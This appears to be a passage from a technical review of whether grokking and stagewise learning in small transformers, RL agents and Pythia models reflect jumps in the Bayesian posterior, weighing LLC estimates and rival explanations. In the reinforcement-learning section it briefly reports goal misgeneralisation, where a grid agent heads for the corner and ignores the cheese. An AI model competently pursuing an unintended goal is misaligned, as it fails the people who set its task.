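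Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured the volumes of the two kinds of solution in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 67 from half of all pairs. Their sampler records how often it has visited each combination of training loss and test accuracy, and pushes the weights towards those it has visited less. From this record they calculated how much of weight space, within fixed limits on the size of the weights, has each combination.

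At low training loss, generalising networks occupied far more volume than memorising ones. Networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, still spent a long time at memorising solutions. A harder rule, $x^2+y$, gave the same pattern. On a control rule, $x^3+xy^2+y$, trained networks never generalised, and neither did the solutions with the most volume.

This is good evidence that the posterior favours generalisation before training gets there, at least for this network and half of the data. But Zhang and colleagues reject the comparison with freezing. They would expect a barrier between memorising and generalising networks to appear as a range of test accuracy with unusually little volume, and they found no such range at low loss. They compare grokking to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast to crystallise and whose atoms rearrange very slowly. Their map has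 only two dimensions, training loss and test accuracy, so it could miss a barrier between networks that are similar on both but far apart in weight space.

### The LLC during grokking

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Ben Cullen and colleagues looked for the same preference in the LLC. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the pairs modulo 53. The network has 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input. They repeated the training with 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC during training from the training pairs alone.

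The LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. The average curvature of the loss also peaked before the networks generalised. Afterwards, the curvature rose again while the LLC estimate kept falling until it levelled off. Larger step sizes gave shorter delays and lower peaks.

The measured fall in the LLC fits the idea that training moves to a region with more posterior probability. Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, but these don't predict a fall. For this network, the formulas give at most 27,136 for a memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising one. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorising one is calculated with the first layer frozen, which leaves out most of the weights. The generalising figure would be lower if the network used fewer distinct hidden units,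 but it would drop below 27,136 only if the network used fewer than about 344 of its 1,024.

The evidence that the LLC falls therefore rests on estimates whose absolute values Cullen and colleagues don't trust. They also treat which region the posterior prefers and when SGD reaches it as separate questions, and they don't treat training time as a dataset size. The LLC could fall during grokking simply because the general rule needs less precise weights, whatever drives the network towards it.

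### Does free energy set the waiting time?

Lakkapragada tested a more specific link, borrowed from the Arrhenius law in chemistry. Under this law, a reaction's rate falls exponentially with the height of its energy barrier divided by the temperature. Lakkapragada's version replaces the barrier with the change in free energy between the memorising and generalising networks, calculated from their losses and estimated LLCs.

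He trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the waiting time had a negative slope against the change in free energy, but the points scattered widely around the line. He calls this consistent with the hypothesis.

This is weak support. The paper defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one, so a drop would be positive, but it then describes the change as negative. We therefore can't tell whether larger drops went with longer or shorter waits. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that never grokked, which may include those with the longest waits.

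A more basic problem is that the waiting time depends on the free-energy barrier between two regions as well as the difference in their free energies. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating these barriers as future work.

His runs of the toy autoencoder were inconclusive because the result depended on how he detected transitions. When he counted a transition wherever the smoothed loss fell by at least a tenth of its total drop, the slope was positive and the transition times formed three clusters. Without smoothing, the slope was negative.

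Another of Lakkapragada's experiments raises doubts about the LLC estimates used to calculate these free energies. For polynomials fitted to 500 points, the estimates were well below the exact value, which is about half the degree. A plausible reason is that high powers of a number between −1 and 1 hardly affect the output, and that 500 points can't determine the 1,001 coefficients of his largest polynomial. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to different polynomials agreeing on the limited range of inputs he used, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

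Changing the temperature is a better test of an Arrhenius law. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with a three-layer linear network of 170 weights that had two patterns to learn. They first trained it with a weight penalty so strong that it learned only one pattern, then reduced the penalty so that learning both became the better solution. At one setting, the network took about 5,500 passes over the data to learn the second pattern, while networks that started from random weights learned both in about ten passes.

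When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the step size over a factor of ten, the logarithm of the escape time rose almost exactly in proportion to the batch size divided by the step size, as the law predicts. The barrier they inferred was about 50 times higher than the lowest ridge between the solutions. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. So noise can carry a network over a barrier after a long delay. But these networks were stuck behind the barrier only because Ersoy and Wiesner had put them there, and a linear network can't memorise this kind of data.

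### A first-order transition in data, noise or width

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) presents the best-known Bayesian theory of grokking. The theory describes the posterior and doesn't include training time. Changing the number of examples, the noise level or the network's width causes the transition.

Rubin and colleagues first train a network on a function with a large linear part and a smaller cubic part. Before the transition, the hidden units' weights vary around zero and the network mostly fails to learn the cubic part. At the transition, some units line up with the direction that determines the right answer while the rest stay as they were. They compare this mixed phase to the first droplets in a compressed vapour. With more data, all the units line up. The whole network changes more gradually than the individual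 units, which jump.

The transition occurs when

$$\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN} \approx 30.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, $d$ the number of inputs and $N$ the number of hidden units, while $\sigma_a^2$ sets the prior on the output weights. With the paper's settings of 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 hidden units, the transition is at a noise variance of 0.18. Doubling that variance would double the number of examples needed for the transition.

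To check this, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks with Langevin dynamics until they reached equilibrium, varying the noise rather than the dataset size. The networks began to learn the cubic part near the predicted noise level, and the change became sharper as the researchers scaled up the system. An infinitely wide network, whose posterior is a Gaussian process, would need about 500,000 examples instead of 3,000 to learn the cubic part. The Gaussian approximation that Mingard and colleagues used would miss the jump.

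For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved the theory's equations numerically with a modulus of 401. The mixed phase began at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ended at about 0.175, by which point the error had fallen by 30%. The calculation uses all possible pairs of numbers, leaving none to test on, and they acknowledge that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory explains how a posterior can suddenly gain new features, but not why a network would generalize only long after it reaches perfect training accuracy.

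Zhang and colleagues say their results overturn this theory, but the two findings may be compatible, because half of all pairs may be well beyond the point where the old valley disappears.

### Thresholds that depend on patience

Under the data-size claim, finished networks should change at the dataset size where the posterior jumps. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 small transformers on modular addition for each combination of 13 prime moduli and 10 training fractions. They measured how concentrated the networks' internal representations were in a few directions, since such concentration is typical of the general rule for addition. The concentration changed when the training set contained about 39% of all pairs, and the change was sharper for larger moduli. In a second set of runs, with moduli up to 397, the change came at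 about 42%. Bi and colleagues couldn't determine whether it was a jump or a continuous transition.

These runs lasted 40,000 steps, and a time limit can make a long delay look like a threshold. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 16 networks on each of three fractions of the pairs modulo 113, for up to 40,000 passes:

| Training fraction | Networks that grokked | When those runs stopped |
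|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 of 16 | None |
| 30% | 11 of 16 | After pass 31,000 |
| 40% | 16 of 16 | Passes 4,372 to 26,838 |

Each run stopped after 1,000 passes with test accuracy of at least 99%. With a limit of 30,000 passes, no run at 30% would have counted as a success, and the threshold would have appeared higher. The runs at 40% all used the same training pairs, and so had the same posterior, but some took six times as long as others.

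Running Zhang and colleagues' sampler at smaller training fractions would show where the generalising region stops dominating. Longer training runs could then show whether the threshold in finished networks moves towards that fraction.

### Delays without a barrier

Weight decay offers a simpler explanation of the delay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier et al., 2025) shows that training with a small weight decay $\lambda$ first follows nearly the same path as training without it, until the loss stops falling. The weights then shrink without raising the loss, over a time of order $1/\lambda$. If the general rule needs smaller weights than memorising does, the network eventually reaches it. This is compatible with a posterior that favours generalisation, since weight decay acts like a Gaussian prior on the weights, but the drift can happen without noise or a barrier to cross.

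But shrinking weights can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser based on their sampler, and the network it trained generalised within about 2,000 steps, with almost no delay, while the network's weights grew.

In another account, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Kumar and colleagues, the network first fits the training data using nearly random features and only later learns better ones. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a model that separates two such stages. One input always gives the right label but is very weak, and hundreds of others are random. The model multiplies the weak input by two weights in turn, so the input's influence starts small and grows slowly, as in the two-weight network that learns $y=sx$. Meanwhile, the model fits most of the training labels using the random inputs.

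With 400 examples and 360 random inputs, the random inputs can account for about 90% of the variation in the labels. That is enough for very high training accuracy, but the squared error stays above zero until the model learns the useful input. Learning it takes time roughly proportional to $1/(\varepsilon q)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the useful input and $q$, here 0.1, is the share of label variation that the random inputs can't account for. The model groks without noise or weight decay, at close to the predicted times. Too much weight decay (above about 0.00017 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$) prevents it from reaching the accuracy target.

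Noise could also cause a slow drift without a barrier, as in Larsson's theorem. Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, similarly compares grokking to a chemical reaction driven by entropy, in which the weights wander into the region with more volume. These explanations make different predictions about simple changes to training:

| Cause of the delay | Halve the step size | Remove the gradient noise |
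|---|---|---|
| Noise carries the weights over a barrier | Exponentially more steps | No grokking |
| Noise makes the weights drift | About four times as many steps | No grokking |
| Weight decay shrinks the weights | About twice as many steps | Little change |
| Features grow slowly | About twice as many steps | Little change |

Removing weight decay would separate the last two. For modular arithmetic, the measured effect of step size doesn't match any row. Opus and Lu cite a study by Kataria of 384 network configurations, in which the time to grok varied roughly as step size to the power −0.50 and weight decay to the power −0.64. Halving the step size therefore made grokking take only about 1.4 times as long. This counts against a fixed barrier, but the fit was loose and several causes may act together.

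In the same study, doubling the data cut the wait by about three quarters. More data could do this by making the generalising region more probable and easier to reach, but Gning and Dohmatob's model predicts an even larger effect without a posterior. Going from 400 to 800 examples raises $q$ from 0.1 to 0.55, so the model learns the useful input more than five times as fast.

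## Stages in small transformers

In transformers, researchers estimate the LLC at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and see whether it changes when the network's internal structure does. They use this method because nobody has listed a transformer's solutions, as Chen and colleagues did for the toy autoencoder, and sampling the whole posterior would take too much computation.

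### Dividing a run into stages

Hoogland and colleagues did this for two transformers. One was a language model with 3.4 million weights in two attention layers, trained on about 5 billion tokens of text. The other had 52,000 weights and learned linear regression. Each of its prompts contained input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the network predicted each output from the pairs before it. Both networks saw each example only once, so the number of examples seen was proportional to the number of training steps.

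The researchers smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They reasoned by analogy with the posterior, which stays around one solution between jumps and so has a constant LLC there. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how small a slope counts as level. Once the researchers have chosen these, a program can find the stages without human judgement.

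The language model went through five stages:

| Steps | LLC | What the network learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Rises | Bigrams: which token tends to follow the current one | Its predictions came within 0.3 of the best possible bigram score |
| 900–6,500 | Rises | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss on these sequences fell faster than elsewhere, and deleting position information began to hurt |
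| 6,500–8,500 | Falls | First half of the induction mechanism | Two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Second half of the induction mechanism | Two second-layer heads found earlier copies of the current token, and predictions improved late in a text |
| 17,000–50,000 | Too noisy to interpret | No significant change found | – |

During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to write to and read from the same directions in the network's internal activations. Neither their attention patterns nor the network's output showed induction yet.

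The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, so they are unlikely to be noise. In the regression network, the LLC marked four boundaries, while standard measures of curvature marked only one. But Hoogland and colleagues found the stages first and then looked for changes that coincided with them. With many possible measurements and only a few boundaries, some matches could be due to chance, and they did not estimate how many.

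A one-layer language model also moved on from bigrams at step 900, but its LLC had already levelled off around step 400 and then dropped. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why, so a plateau in the LLC doesn't always correspond to a known change in what the network does.

### What an LLC curve can establish

These experiments show that estimated complexity and internal structure often change together. They can't show that the posterior jumps at the same points, because that would require measuring the free energies of two regions of parameter space at a range of dataset sizes. The complexity estimator also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints aren't.

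The estimates also have a fixed, coarse resolution. For the language model, the sampler's $n\beta$ was about 22 throughout, the value that Watanabe's choice of $\beta$ gives for 100 sequences. The training run had used 90,000 sequences by step 900 and 1.7 million by step 17,000.

The match also does not establish a cause. A new attention head tends to raise the LLC regardless of why it formed, as does a new corner in the toy autoencoder. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work.

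Other explanations of similar stages don't require a posterior. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes networks whose heads all learn the most important position first and then specialise in different positions. A simplified model of noiseless gradient descent reproduces both stages. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained transformers on artificial grammars. The transformers first learned three-token statistics and then learned the rules of the grammar in stages. Counting the final tokens compatible with those statistics predicted the loss in the first stage.

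One could test for a link to the posterior by fully training separate language models on, say, 90,000 and 1.7 million sequences. If the data-size claim holds and the posterior for the smaller dataset favours bigrams, the model trained on it should never progress beyond them. The work on sparse attention found a hint of this in its own task, where networks that had little data and stopped training early resembled simpler predictors that use only the most important positions. But early stopping also limits training time, so the result doesn't separate the effect of time from that of data.

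### From ridge regression to remembered tasks

Carroll and colleagues studied a change between two solutions that they could write down exactly. Their main network had 2.65 million weights and learned a harder version of the regression problem. The hidden rule, or task, is a list of eight numbers $t$. Each output is the dot product of $t$ with the input, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. Every training prompt used a task from a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

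There are two good ways to estimate the task from the pairs in a prompt. Ridge regression assumes that it could be any list of eight numbers, with a bell-curve prior on each. If $X$ contains the inputs so far and $Y$ the outputs, the estimate is

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

The memorising solution assumes that the task is one of the $M$ in the training set. Its estimate is an average of those tasks in which better-fitting ones count for more:

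$$\hat t_{\text{memory}} = \frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\,t_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Here $E_m$ is task $m$'s total squared error on the pairs so far. Carroll and colleagues call this predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error.

For example, suppose a task is a single number, the training tasks are −1 and 2, and the first pair in a prompt is an input of 1 with an output of 1.5. Ridge regression estimates the task as 1.33, and the memorising solution as 2.00. If the true task is 2, the memorising solution is right to two decimal places after one noisy pair, but ridge regression is much closer if the task is a new one, such as 1.4.

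Both estimates are Bayesian, but they use a posterior over tasks given one prompt. This does not establish whether the posterior over the network's weights jumps from one solution to the other.

Carroll and colleagues trained networks on between 1 and 32,768 tasks, and one on an unlimited supply:

| Number of tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to the memorising solution |
| 6 and 8 | Slight detour towards ridge regression |
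| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge regression first, then the memorising solution |
| 182 and 256 | Ends somewhere between the two |
| 362 or more | To ridge regression, and stays there |

Loss on new tasks served as the measure of when a network was closest to the general solution. This loss was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 training tasks, step 3,180 with 32 and step 14,700 with 128. After that, the network got worse at new tasks while it improved on its training tasks.

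### The free energy account

Carroll and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between loss and LLC. With very few tasks, the memorising solution should have both a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression, so the posterior should not favour ridge regression first. With more tasks, the memorising solution's LLC should rise above that of ridge regression, and the posterior would then jump from ridge regression to the memorising solution as $n$ grows. Adding tasks also shrinks the memorising solution's advantage in loss, so the jump should come at a larger $n$.

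To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the finished networks. With large task sets, the estimates converged to a single value, which they took as the LLC of ridge regression. Networks trained on small task sets had memorised their tasks. With the fewest tasks, their LLCs were below the ridge regression value. The LLC rose as tasks were added and passed that value at about the number of tasks where the detour appeared. Above 32 tasks, it unexpectedly stopped rising. They suspect that those networks only approximated the memorising solution.

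Panwar and colleagues had already reported the detour, so the account explains a known result rather than predicting a new one. The crossing of the LLCs did test the account, because it could have failed to appear. But the test required networks that had finished training, so the method couldn't have forecast the runs, unlike Lavie and colleagues' calculation of the copying threshold.

Predicting timing is a harder test, which Carroll and colleagues didn't attempt quantitatively. A rough calculation from the definitions of the two predictors puts the memorising solution's advantage in loss at about 1.6 with 32 tasks and 1.4 with 128. Since the LLC estimates are level over this range, the sample size at which the posterior favours both solutions equally should change by only about 15%. But the training step at which the networks turned away from ridge regression increased 4.6-fold.

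The absolute numbers don't match either. If the LLCs of the two solutions differed by 200, the tie with 32 tasks would be at about 840 sequences, fewer than the 1,024 in the first batch. A much larger difference is implausible at the sampler's settings, because an estimate of 200 already means that nearby weights do almost as badly as a network that always answers zero. Defending the training-time claim would require a rule that counts thousands of training sequences as one Bayesian example and that changes with the number of tasks.

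With 362 tasks or more, the networks should eventually have left ridge regression too. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including that training was too short, but each run used 154 million sequences, which should be more than enough for the posterior to favour the memorising solution. That solution's loss is still about 1.2 lower with 362 tasks, and an LLC can't exceed half the number of weights, or 1.3 million here. The posterior should therefore switch by about 18 million sequences, unless the neglected constants are enormous.

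That leaves two main possibilities. The first is that the network can't represent the memorising solution well enough. Storing 362 tasks takes only about 2,900 numbers, but two layers may be too few to compare a prompt accurately with all of them. Smaller networks stopped memorising at slightly lower numbers of tasks, which fits this explanation. The second is that SGD stays at ridge regression after the posterior has shifted to the memorising solution. Carroll and colleagues found that the LLC began a general decline at roughly the point in training when these networks would have had to switch. They suggest the networks may have become less able to change by then.

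*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives a more quantitative Bayesian account of such changes. It describes a network's behaviour as a mixture of a memorising and a generalising predictor, in proportions that depend on their losses and complexities. It assumes that networks prefer simpler predictors and that loss falls as a power of the amount of data. The proportions are a posterior over only these two predictors, so even a close fit would not show that the posterior over the network's weights had jumped.

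### Regret in place of loss

An agent that learns from rewards isn't given correct answers to assign probabilities to, so the usual likelihood isn't available. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and colleagues replace the loss with regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the agent's own. Their generalised posterior is proportional to $e^{-nG_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $G_n(w)$ estimates the regret of weights $w$ from $n$ episodes.

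The episodes come from agents with weights other than $w$, usually earlier versions of the same agent. To correct for this, the estimate multiplies each episode's regret by the probability of the episode under $w$, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. With this change, Elliott and colleagues prove a free energy formula of the same form as Watanabe's, under certain conditions. These conditions hold, for example, when the environment is deterministic and the solution is optimal. For a suboptimal solution, an extra condition has to be checked case by case.

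They tested the theory on a simulated mouse in an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse receives a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward shrinks by 2% for each extra step it takes. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. They trained 25 networks, and 23 went through all three of these phases:

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
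|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose. If training stopped in the second phase, the agent would head for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues see this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. They think a posterior can favour a simple policy over a better one when there is little data, so the behaviour may not come from a failure of optimisation.

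A statistical test ruled out a linear relationship between the LLC and regret, so the LLC wasn't just another measure of it. Elliott and colleagues repeated the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where second-phase and third-phase agents perform equally well. The LLC often still jumped or changed slope at the transition, although these estimates were much noisier.

However, the main estimates may not be very local. With $n\beta = 1{,}000$, an LLC of 329 means the sampled weights averaged 0.33 more regret than the trained agent. A second-phase agent has a regret of roughly 0.37, because it misses the cheese in about 43% of episodes. The weights sampled around a third-phase agent therefore performed almost as badly, on average, as a second-phase agent.

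Taken at face value, these numbers imply that the second and third phases have equal posterior probability at about 4,600 episodes. But the size of the reward is arbitrary. Doubling it would double the difference in regret and move this point to about 2,100 episodes, without changing the LLCs. The theory can therefore predict the order of the phases, but the timing it predicts depends on the arbitrary size of the reward.

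One result on timing goes against the theory. Elliott and colleagues point out that putting the cheese in random places more often strengthens the incentive to leave the first phase. If the LLCs stay the same, the posterior tie should come earlier. But in a regression on the training settings, fitted to their runs without using free energy, raising the share of random placements from 40% to 70% delayed the second phase by about 200 steps.

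The phases a run passed through also depended on the settings. When the reward shrank by only 1% per step and the cheese was in a random place in 60% or 70% of episodes, every run went straight from the first phase to the third. A posterior can also skip an intermediate region, but Elliott and colleagues didn't calculate whether it would here.

### When the LLC falls

In all three studies, the LLC estimate also fell at times. In the language model it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and in the 52,000-weight regression network it fell over two long stages between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Carroll and colleagues saw it fall late in training in all their networks, and Elliott and colleagues saw it fall within the third phase of every run.

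The best clue to why the LLC fell comes from the regression network. During the two stages, its predictions kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on unusually large inputs, and many of its layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the network's internal activations, shrank almost to zero. If such a weight is exactly zero, some of the later weights that depend on it can take any value without affecting the output, and each one that becomes completely free lowers the LLC by a half. The network trained without weight decay, so no explicit penalty was shrinking the weights. Hoogland and colleagues caution that the layer-normalisation weights were only close to zero, and that it isn't known how much of the fall in the LLC this effect explains.

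The posterior's preference for degenerate solutions doesn't explain the fall in LLC if the later region has no higher loss. In that case the free energy formula predicts no jump, because the posterior would have favoured the later region from the start. Hoogland and colleagues recognise this difficulty and call a full theory of these stages an open problem. Theories of deep linear networks don't solve it, because in them, too, complexity only rises.

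If these declines are transitions between regions, they are evidence against the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Chen and colleagues didn't find evidence of this kind in the toy autoencoder. Carroll and colleagues note that the terms the formula neglects could still allow such a jump in the posterior, for example if the prior favoured the more complex region, but nobody has measured those terms here.

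Alternatively, the whole decline could happen within one region. SGD might enter the region at a less degenerate point and then drift towards a more degenerate one, much as in Larsson's theorem. The posterior would be concentrated around the more degenerate point from the start, so these stages would come from the way SGD moves and have no Bayesian counterpart.

The fall in the language model's complexity is harder to explain. It lasted only 2,000 steps and came while the first half of the induction mechanism was forming, when one would expect complexity to rise. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may have to do with how the attention heads interact, but they haven't tested this.

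## What has been measured in large language models

In models with more than 100 million weights, some researchers have found sudden changes during training without measuring anything Bayesian. Others have sampled the posterior around a model's weights, but mostly not at the points in training where sudden changes occur.

### Sudden changes in training

An early example comes from BERT, a model with about 110 million weights that learns by filling in missing words. Angelica Chen and colleagues found that, within a short stretch of training, some of its attention heads began to link grammatically related words. The loss dropped steeply at the same time, and the model's scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards.

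Most later studies use Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order and released 154 checkpoints of each. The checkpoints are from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps.

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. They ran 96 long documents through the checkpoints and described the activations at each layer with two numbers. One measures how easily a document's activations can be distinguished from those of other documents, and the other counts the directions in which activations vary within a document. In eight trained models from five families, both numbers settled into the same narrow range in the deeper layers. In most untrained networks, they drifted out of that range.

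Between steps 256 and 512, the share of Pythia-1.4B's deep-layer measurements inside this range rose from almost none to the vast majority. A measure of how far the change at one layer carries into the next fell abruptly to near zero in the same interval. The rate at which different documents' paths through the layers converge became positive without a jump. Song and colleagues interpret these changes together as a phase transition.

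There is no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so we can't tell how sudden the change was. That interval is as long as all the training before it, though it looks short on a logarithmic axis, and the model read about 540 million tokens during it. The first measure counts how many measurements fall on one side of a boundary, so it would jump even if all the documents drifted steadily and crossed the boundary at about the same time. The second measure doesn't depend on the boundary, so it is better evidence of an abrupt change.

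*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) studied 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. It compared each model's predictions with those of n-gram predictors, which are based on how often a word follows the previous $n-1$ words. Early in training, the models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies. Later they resembled predictions based on word pairs, then triples, and so on up to five-word sequences, the longest tested. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse.

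The same order appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two designs that aren't transformers. When Michaelov and colleagues trained all three designs on the same text, the models' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards.

A posterior would probably also move from word frequencies to longer patterns as data accumulated. But gradient descent alone could produce this order, since the most common patterns contribute most to the loss. The three designs have different weight spaces, and presumably different LLCs, so their close agreement suggests that the statistics of the text largely determine the order. The phases also overlap, with one correlation rising as another falls, so they need not involve jumps.

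### Sampling around a checkpoint

In large language models, researchers sample weights only near a checkpoint, as they do when estimating the LLC. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* calls this the checkpoint's "local Bayesian model". At the next checkpoint, they centre the samples on that checkpoint's weights.

SGD therefore determines where each of these models is centred. A series of them can show how the region around the weights changes during training, but not whether the full posterior would have followed the same path. Local samples also can't be used to compare the total posterior probability of distant regions.

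Three projects have applied local sampling or closely related measurements to large Pythia models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports LLC estimates. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how training examples affect one another's loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measures the shape of the loss around each attention head and each other main block.

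| Quantity | Main models | Checkpoints | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion weights | Steps 2,000 to 90,000 | How coarsely the weights can be rounded |
| Influence between examples | Pythia-2.8B | No series through training | Retraining much smaller models |
| Shape of the loss around each component | Pythia-1B | All 154 | Switching components off |

### How good the LLC estimates are

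If a solution is degenerate, rounding its weights should raise the loss only slightly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* tested the LLC estimates by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values and finding the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98.

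The fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both quantities rise during training and the fits leave out some checkpoints. By the paper's own formula, changes in the LLC during training should also be too small to have a visible effect on rounding. The LLC adds about $\lambda/d$ bits per weight at this loss limit, where $d$ is the number of weights. The estimates are in the hundreds, so for the 6.9-billion-weight model this is roughly a ten-millionth of a bit. The test supports the direction in which the estimates move but not their absolute values, which the paper lists among the method's problems.

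The samples may also be too far from the checkpoint. The LLC estimates used $n\beta = 30$, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' loss was on average 3.3 per token higher than the checkpoint's. This is equivalent to giving the right token about 1/28 of the probability the checkpoint gave it. By Watanabe's rule for choosing $\beta$, $n\beta = 30$ corresponds to a dataset of about 150 sequences, while Pythia had already read about two million by step 2,000.

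Ji and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, the Langevin sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they strengthened the sampler's pull towards the checkpoint enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull, not the data.

They instead perturbed one component at a time by a small amount. When they perturbed weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the predictions hardly changed and the loss was almost exactly a quadratic bowl. From the curvatures, they calculated what an LLC estimate would be at different values of $n\beta$.

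Over the upper part of the range studied, a hundredfold increase in $n\beta$ made the LLC estimate about 16 times as large. If each component had a single well-defined LLC at this scale, the estimate would level off as $n\beta$ grew. The curvatures range continuously from steep to almost flat, so more directions start to matter as the amount of data grows. This is close to Vaintrob's objection that when strengths decrease gradually, there is no clear division between directions that matter and directions that don't. It also means there is no single LLC to put into the free energy formula when predicting a critical sample size.

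### Influence between examples

The method of Kreer and colleagues uses an identity from statistical physics. Giving a training example slightly more weight changes the posterior average of another example's loss at a rate equal to minus the covariance of the two losses across posterior samples. So if the two losses usually rise and fall together, training more on one example should lower the loss on the other. In Pythia-2.8B, the method linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three".

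To check the estimates, they retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data. The Bayesian method predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, a leading method based on curvature. The Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much computation, so for those they compared only the computing resources each method used. They suggest tracking influences through training as future work.

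*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses a related covariance, called a susceptibility, to measure how attention heads respond to individual tokens in 780,000 pieces of text. The largest application that Ji and colleagues mention is to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' answers.

These methods could be useful even if the posterior never jumps. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* used susceptibilities to predict which training data would help a transformer with 15 million weights learn a skill fastest. The skill was generating grids of occupied and empty sites with a connected path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities implied that the model would learn this faster from sparser grids, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

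### Did anyone sample across a transition?

The LLC estimates begin at step 2,000, so they don't cover the earlier change that Song and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B. From step 2,000 on, the LLC rose smoothly in every model with more than 70 million weights.

Ji and colleagues covered the earlier steps, but their task was bracket matching, which Pythia-1B learned gradually and only in part. One of their measurements, which compares the fourth-order rise in the loss with the second-order rise, peaked between steps 128 and 512. That overlaps with the change in Pythia-1.4B and may deserve a closer look. However, the peak describes how quickly the loss around one checkpoint departs from a quadratic, and it doesn't show that another region of weight space was gaining posterior probability. The fourth-order part also followed nearly the same course in all 144 components, which suggests a general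 trend rather than the formation of a particular mechanism.

### Hidden jumps and apparent ones

A loss curve can be smooth even if the model learns in jumps. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each of which matters for one token in 1,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. It learns each skill abruptly, in 1% of the number of steps it has already trained for. It learns the skills between steps 100 and 100,000, at points evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

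Each skill lowers the average loss by only 0.002, so no single jump will be visible if the loss varies by 0.01 from batch to batch. Doubling the number of steps adds about 100 skills and lowers the loss by 0.2, so the curve looks smooth. At any moment, the model is in the middle of learning one or two skills. If each skill also raises the LLC by 0.5, the LLC climbs by 500 along an equally smooth curve. A posterior that gained the skills one at a time as data accumulated would look just as smooth.

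If we knew which tokens depended on a particular skill, we could plot the loss on those tokens alone and see it fall abruptly by 2. Without that knowledge, we can't tell whether a smooth loss curve is made up of a thousand jumps or has none.

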